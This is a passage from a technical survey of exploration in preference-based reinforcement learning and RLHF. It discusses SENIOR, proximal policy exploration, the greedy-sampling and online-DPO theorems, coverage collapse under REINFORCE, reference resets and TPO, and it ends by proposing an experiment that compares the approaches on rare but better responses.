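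Recent behaviour may still cover too little, since the next policy will go slightly beyond it. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that reward models are reliable on trajectories like those in the labelled data, but less so on the unfamiliar ones that an exploring policy produces. Its method sends the agent into regions close to the current policy where labelled data are sparse. It also has the judge compare a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so that the reward model learns about new behaviour without losing accuracy on the old.

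In continuous control tasks, this method used both labels and experience more efficiently than the baselines. An earlier version of the work, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also reports that encouraging variety in the labelled behaviour made the labels substantially more useful. The method widens coverage a little at a time, so it suits tasks where behaviour can improve gradually. Because it explores near the current policy, it may never find better behaviour that can only be reached through much worse behaviour.

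### Rare states that people prefer

Using preferences to decide where to explore is the idea of Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, a method for robot arms. Its bonus for a gripper position $p$ depends on the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\mathcal P}(p)}{\hat f_{\mathcal E}(p)}$$

where $\hat f_{\mathcal P}$ is how densely the labelled preference data cover that position and $\hat f_{\mathcal E}$ is how densely the agent's own experience does. SENIOR rescales the ratio to lie between 0 and 1, adds a small multiple of it to the learned reward, and reduces that multiple over time. For example, if positions near a door's lock have a density of 0.2 in the preference data and 0.02 in the agent's experience, the ratio is 10. For empty space with the two densities reversed, it is 0.1.

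SENIOR also chooses which clips to compare. From a random set of pairs, it keeps the 30% with the most movement, since a clip of a motionless arm gives a judge little basis for a preference. Among these, it picks pairs in which the gripper moves along different lines. The calculation finds the main line of movement in each clip but not which way the gripper travels along it, so it can't distinguish pushing a door open from pulling it shut.

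Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six simulated tasks involving doors, windows and a handle, with five runs per task. They added it to PEBBLE and to MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the preference data. All methods began with PEBBLE's exploration phase. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
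|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| PEBBLE with RUNE's bonus | 56% | 60% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with RUNE's bonus | 59% | 70% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |

SENIOR raised final success by 33 points over PEBBLE and 43 over MRN, while adding RUNE's bonus to the same two methods raised it by 7 and 16. In the door-locking task, MRN with SENIOR reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, and the other methods needed 1,000 or more. SENIOR's two parts, its choice of clips and its exploration bonus, each improved on plain MRN, and the combination learned fastest. The choice of clips helped more in door locking, and the bonus helped more in pressing the handle. In door locking, the SENIOR agent concentrated its movements around the lock within 200,000 steps, while an agent with RUNE's bonus did not.

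The labels again came from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Because this judge labels every pair correctly, the gains can't come from SENIOR's clips being easier to compare. With human judges, easier comparisons could be a further advantage, and perhaps a large one, because success rates fell sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong.

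They also trained policies for four tasks in simulation and ran the best one from each method on a real arm, 20 times per task. SENIOR with MRN opened a door in 85% of attempts, opened a box in 90% and closed a box in 60%. The best rates among the other methods were 55%, 55% and 35%. SENIOR with MRN tied with MRN and RUNE's bonus at 100% on closing a door.

SENIOR and RUNE differ most in the bonus they give a state that appears in no labelled clip. RUNE's bonus is likely to be high, because the reward models have no data on that state to make their predictions agree. SENIOR's bonus is close to zero, however rarely the agent visits the state, because the state's density in the preference data is close to zero. SENIOR can bring an agent back to a promising state it has seldom visited, but only after the exploration phase or the policy's own randomness has taken the agent there and the judge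 has seen a clip of it.

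## Whether training can reach behaviour the starting model rarely produces

The four approaches differ most in how they handle behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. A pessimistic learner neglects such behaviour by design, and a learner that selects comparisons has to wait until the policy samples it. The theorems about the other two approaches seem to contradict each other. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that a learner can rely on fresh samples from its current policy. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which also relies on such samples, can miss the better of two responses for a very long time.

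### The exponential term in both theorems

The two results are compatible, because both contain a term that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck, ½e^(1/(8β)) | Factor in the greedy regret bound, e^(1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 485 million |
| 0.02 | 259 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The greedy algorithm can get stuck on the same two responses. At β = 0.01 it could fall short by at least 1/8 in each of 134,000 rounds, for a total regret of about 17,000. The logarithm of 134,000 is about 12, so a bound proportional to log *T* would need a very large multiplying factor to hold. The values in the two columns are also far apart, and the theorems don't establish where between them a typical problem lies.

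How small β has to be depends on how rare the wanted response is. Suppose B is one unit better than A and the reference policy gives B with probability *p*. The best policy under the penalised objective gives B at least half the time only if

$$\beta \le \frac{1}{\ln\big((1-p)/p\big)}, \qquad \text{and at the largest such } \beta, \quad e^{1/\beta} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| How often the reference policy gives B | Largest β at which the best policy gives B half the time | e^(1/β) at that β |
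|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 | about a million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.048 | about a billion |

With a gap of one unit, the exponential factor is roughly the number of samples needed to see B by chance. The dispute is therefore about how far from the reference policy one wants to go, for example to behaviour it produces once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion.

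### Few labels, many samples

XPO's bound on labels avoids the exponential term. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the cost can return as computation. They count the labels a learner requests separately from the responses it draws, most of which no judge ever sees. In their model, a policy reweights the reference policy by a weighted sum of *d* features:

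$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

The learner may sample from the reference policy or from any policy of this form, but it learns a response's features only by drawing that response. With rewards on a scale of one unit, there are problems where any successful learner must either request labels for a sizeable share of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

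$$\min\big\{\,e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C(\pi^*)\,\big\}$$

responses, where $C(\pi^*)$ is the largest ratio between the best policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. If the best response is rare enough, that is about 22,000 draws at β = 0.05 with 8,000 features, and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01 with a million features.

The proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among a great many others. A policy of the above form is unlikely to produce that response unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search through directions, whose number grows exponentially with *d*, or keep drawing from the reference policy until the response appears. In the two-action example, XPO tried B in the second round because there was only one direction to search. With thousands of features, a bonus for moving away from familiar responses doesn't identify which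 direction to try.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the number of labels small:

1. Draw many pairs from the reference policy, and request rewards for a pair only if its difference in features is poorly covered by the pairs labelled so far.
2. Fit a reward to all the labels.
3. Imitate the policy that this reward favours by drawing repeatedly from the reference policy and keeping high-reward responses more often. If a response still differs from the comparison response in a poorly covered way, treat the two as equally good.
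4. Request rewards for the new response and the comparison response, then return to step 2.

Step 1 resembles the selection of informative comparisons, and the last part of step 3 resembles pessimism. The number of labels doesn't depend on $C(\pi^*)$, but the number of draws is proportional to it and also grows with the square of the number of labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten features, rewards between 0 and 1, and β and the target shortfall both at 0.05, the formulas give about 40,000 labels and, if $C(\pi^*)$ is 100, 64 trillion draws. The algorithm shows that few labels can suffice, but it needs too many draws for anyone to run it on a language model.

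Another theorem in the paper covers methods that, like XPO, VPO and SELM, change only the training loss and request labels for responses drawn from ordinary policies of the above form. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no such method can be efficient in both labels and computing time on every problem, even if the time may grow polynomially with $e^{1/\beta}$. XPO's label bound still holds, but in the worst case no efficient procedure can carry out the training step that the bound assumes. Because the theorem is about the hardest problems, the modest gains from bonuses on chatbot tests neither support nor contradict it.

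Training can more easily reach a response that is rare only because it is long. As in the earlier 100-token example, modest ratios for single tokens can multiply to an enormous ratio for the whole response. Foster and colleagues prove that if a learner restarts generation from partial responses and learns the last step first, the work required depends on the ratio per token instead. The steps can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof. The result requires the best policy to have a simple token-by-token form, which a reward for whole responses does not guarantee. It also doesn't help when an answer depends on one step the model would almost never take.

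### How training can lose a response it started with

Even a model that often gives the best response can lose it during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a policy by its *response coverage*, the average number of samples needed to see a best response:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

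A lower number is better. The reference policy in the two-action example scores 100. The average is taken over prompts, so a few hard prompts can dominate it. If 99 prompts need two samples each and one needs a million, the average is about 10,000.

For a single prompt with a coverage of 6, drawing 26 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward finds a best response 99% of the time. The theorem shows that training can need exponentially more samples.

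It concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO builds. If each response has its own adjustable score $\theta_y$ and there is no penalty, one exact step with learning rate α changes the score by

$$\Delta\theta_y = \alpha\, \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The change is proportional to how often the policy already gives the response, so a common response that is nearly the best can gain more than a rarer one that is the best. The table shows one step at α = 0.2 for a policy with three responses.

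| Response | Reward | Probability | Change in score | Relative change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 16.7% | +0.007 | −0.3% |
| Second best | 0.95 | 66.7% | +0.020 | +1.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 16.7% | −0.027 | −3.6% |

The average reward rises from 0.800 to 0.806, but the best response becomes less likely. Its probability keeps falling until it reaches about 12%, and recovers only once the bad response has nearly disappeared.

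In this example the loss is small. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct problems in which it is enormous. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model that needs at most 6 samples, in which the coverage at some point during training reaches

$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} = e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". Cutting ε to a quarter doubles $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which roughly squares this number. The average reward rises throughout the collapse. Training then plateaus for a long time, because the best response is now too rare to affect the gradient much. Getting within ε of the optimum and staying there takes a number of steps at least proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}/(\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon})$.

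These gradients are exact, so sampling noise plays no part, and no two responses share parameters, so learning about one cannot disturb another. The reward is also given rather than learned, so the theorem isolates the policy's side of the problem and shows that a perfect reward model would not prevent the collapse. With a learned reward, the collapse would probably do further harm, because a response that the policy has stopped giving would also stop appearing in new comparisons, and a mistaken score for it would go uncorrected.

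The result holds with any KL penalty towards the base model, or none. To let the policy get within ε of the highest reward, the penalty has to be weak, with β of order ε. If ε is 0.01 and the base model gives the best response one time in six, a β of ε/ln 6, or about 0.0056, is weak enough. The penalty adds $\beta \ln k$ to the effective reward of a response that has become *k* times rarer, so with this β a response must become about 7,800 times rarer to gain 0.05. By then, the policy gives it so rarely that the extra reward barely affects the gradient.

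The greedy-sampling guarantees don't rule out this failure, because they assume that each round ends at the exact optimum of the penalised objective, and the collapse happens before training reaches that optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues add that online DPO with a fixed reference policy is prone to the same collapse, because its loss has the same solution. That seems plausible, but their proof depends on how REINFORCE changes the policy during training, and another method with the same solution can change the policy differently.

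### Resetting the reference policy

Their remedy is to penalise departures from the latest policy instead of the original one. Each round makes the latest policy the new reference, then trains the next policy under a strong penalty. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after *t* rounds and its shortfall in plain reward are

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J^* - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta \log \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}}{t}$$

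An exact round multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The best response therefore becomes more likely relative to every other response, however rare it is. In the three-response example with β = 1, its probability grows from 17% to 19% after one round, 29% after ten and 97% after 100. Gradient steps only approximate an exact round, but the strong penalty keeps each round's target policy close to its starting policy, so they can reach the target before coverage deteriorates much.

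With a starting coverage of 6 and 100 rounds, the theorem requires each new policy to be within a KL divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ from its target. If this holds, then on at least 79% of prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. Developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round, which is unlikely to meet that tolerance. For policies that reweight fixed features, simplified versions of PPO with resets need a number of steps and samples proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$, apart from factors that depend on the features, which is large for small ε but not exponential.

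Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that the training procedures for DeepSeek's models and for Kimi K1.5 and K2 already use resets. SELM and DeepMind's information-directed method also let the reference policy change during training. The theory gives a reason for these choices, but the only experiment in their paper is a small simulation with exact gradients, so how often coverage collapses in real language models is unknown.

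When the reward is learned, resets gradually remove the protection that a fixed penalty gives against data bias. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as a single round at β = 0.1. In the two-action example, that is enough for a mistakenly high score for B to make the policy choose B almost every time, even when B is worse. Resets are therefore safest when new labels arrive between rounds.

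They also preserve only what the base model already has. The number of exact rounds grows with the logarithm of $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$, and for a one-in-a-billion response that logarithm is 21. But a learner that estimates its updates from samples still needs samples in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ itself. Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe the goal as amplifying abilities that sampling from the base model can already reach, and leave open when training can do more.

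### Borrowing coverage from other rewards

If the reference policy rarely gives the best responses, a policy trained on some other reward may give them more often. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the designer has several such rewards, for instance a score for overlap with expert summaries or a reward model trained for another language. Nobody knows in advance how well any of them matches human preferences.

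Suppose the reference policy gives B one time in a million, and one of the borrowed rewards scores B two units above A. At β = 0.1, the best policy for that reward gives B more than 99% of the time, so a person can compare A with B for the first label. Finding that policy may still take a million samples, as the results by Foster and colleagues would suggest, but it requires no human labels.

To choose which policy to borrow from, Huang, Li and colleagues prove that a policy close to the best one in penalised reward also covers the best policy's responses:

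$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] \le 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

Here κ is roughly $e^{2R/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and *R*. At *R* = 1 and β = 1, κ is about 9, and a policy that falls short by 0.1 has a ratio of at most 1.9. At β = 0.05, κ is about 2 × 10¹⁷ and the bound is useless. The exponential term limits this argument too. A high-scoring policy is a reliable guide to rare responses only when the penalty is strong.

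The practical method, TPO, compares the borrowed policies with the current one by win rate. It draws new responses from whichever policy wins most often, with some allowance for uncertainty, and returns to the current policy once it wins more often than the others. In the main experiment, TPO trained T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to summarise news articles, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The borrowed rewards were two measures of similarity to expert summaries and the probabilities that two larger T5 models assigned to each summary. The table shows how often TPO's summaries beat those of three alternatives, averaged over three runs.

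| Round | Iterative DPO without borrowing | Borrowing only from the worst reward | Borrowing only from the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 53.3% | 50.6% |

The margins of error are at most 1.6 points. TPO did slightly better than training without borrowing, and about as well as a designer who knew from the start which reward was best. By the third round it had gone back to using its own samples. The experiment measured win rates, not coverage, so it doesn't show whether the borrowed policies supplied summaries that T5-small would rarely have written.

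A borrowed reward can also share the reward model's blind spots. If every available reward scores B below A, every borrowed policy will produce B even less often than the reference policy does.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of the experiments so far compares all four approaches on responses that are known to be better but rare. The closest one tested the General Exploratory Bonus on maths problems that the starting model had failed twice, but it used no human judges and compared the bonus only with plain DPO.

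A decisive experiment would begin with kinds of response that experts agree are better, such as a particular way of solving a class of problems, or asking about a missing fact before giving advice. The researchers would sample the reference model many times to measure how often it produces each kind, then choose some that appear about once in 10 attempts, some once in 1,000 and some once in 100,000. They would also include rare responses that look impressive but are worse, because otherwise a method that adopts anything unusual would seem to succeed.

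Human judges would supply the labels. Before training, a separate group would compare the rare responses with ordinary ones, to check that people can recognise which are better. If they can't, more exploration won't help.

Four learners would then start from the same model with the same budget: a pessimistic one such as χPO, a greedy one that draws one response in each pair from the reference policy, one with an exploration bonus, and one that selects informative pairs. The budget would have to limit both generated responses and labels, since Foster and colleagues show that a learner can use fewer of one by using more of the other. Running each learner with and without reference resets would separate failures of the reward model from failures of policy training.

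If the policy never changed, a kind of response that occurs once in 1,000 draws would appear about 40 times across 20,000 labels with two draws each, and a kind that occurs once in 100,000 draws would appear 0.4 times on average. Drawing 16 candidates per label would raise the average for the rarer kind to about 3. The greedy learner should therefore do well on the more common kind and usually miss the rarer one, while the selective learner has a fair chance at both.

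The most informative result would be how well the bonus works on the rarest kind of response. If the policy with the bonus learns to give those responses often after drawing far fewer than 100,000 samples, then language models generalise well enough to guide the search, and the worst-case theorems are too pessimistic. If it mostly adopts the impressive but worse responses, the case for pessimism becomes much stronger.
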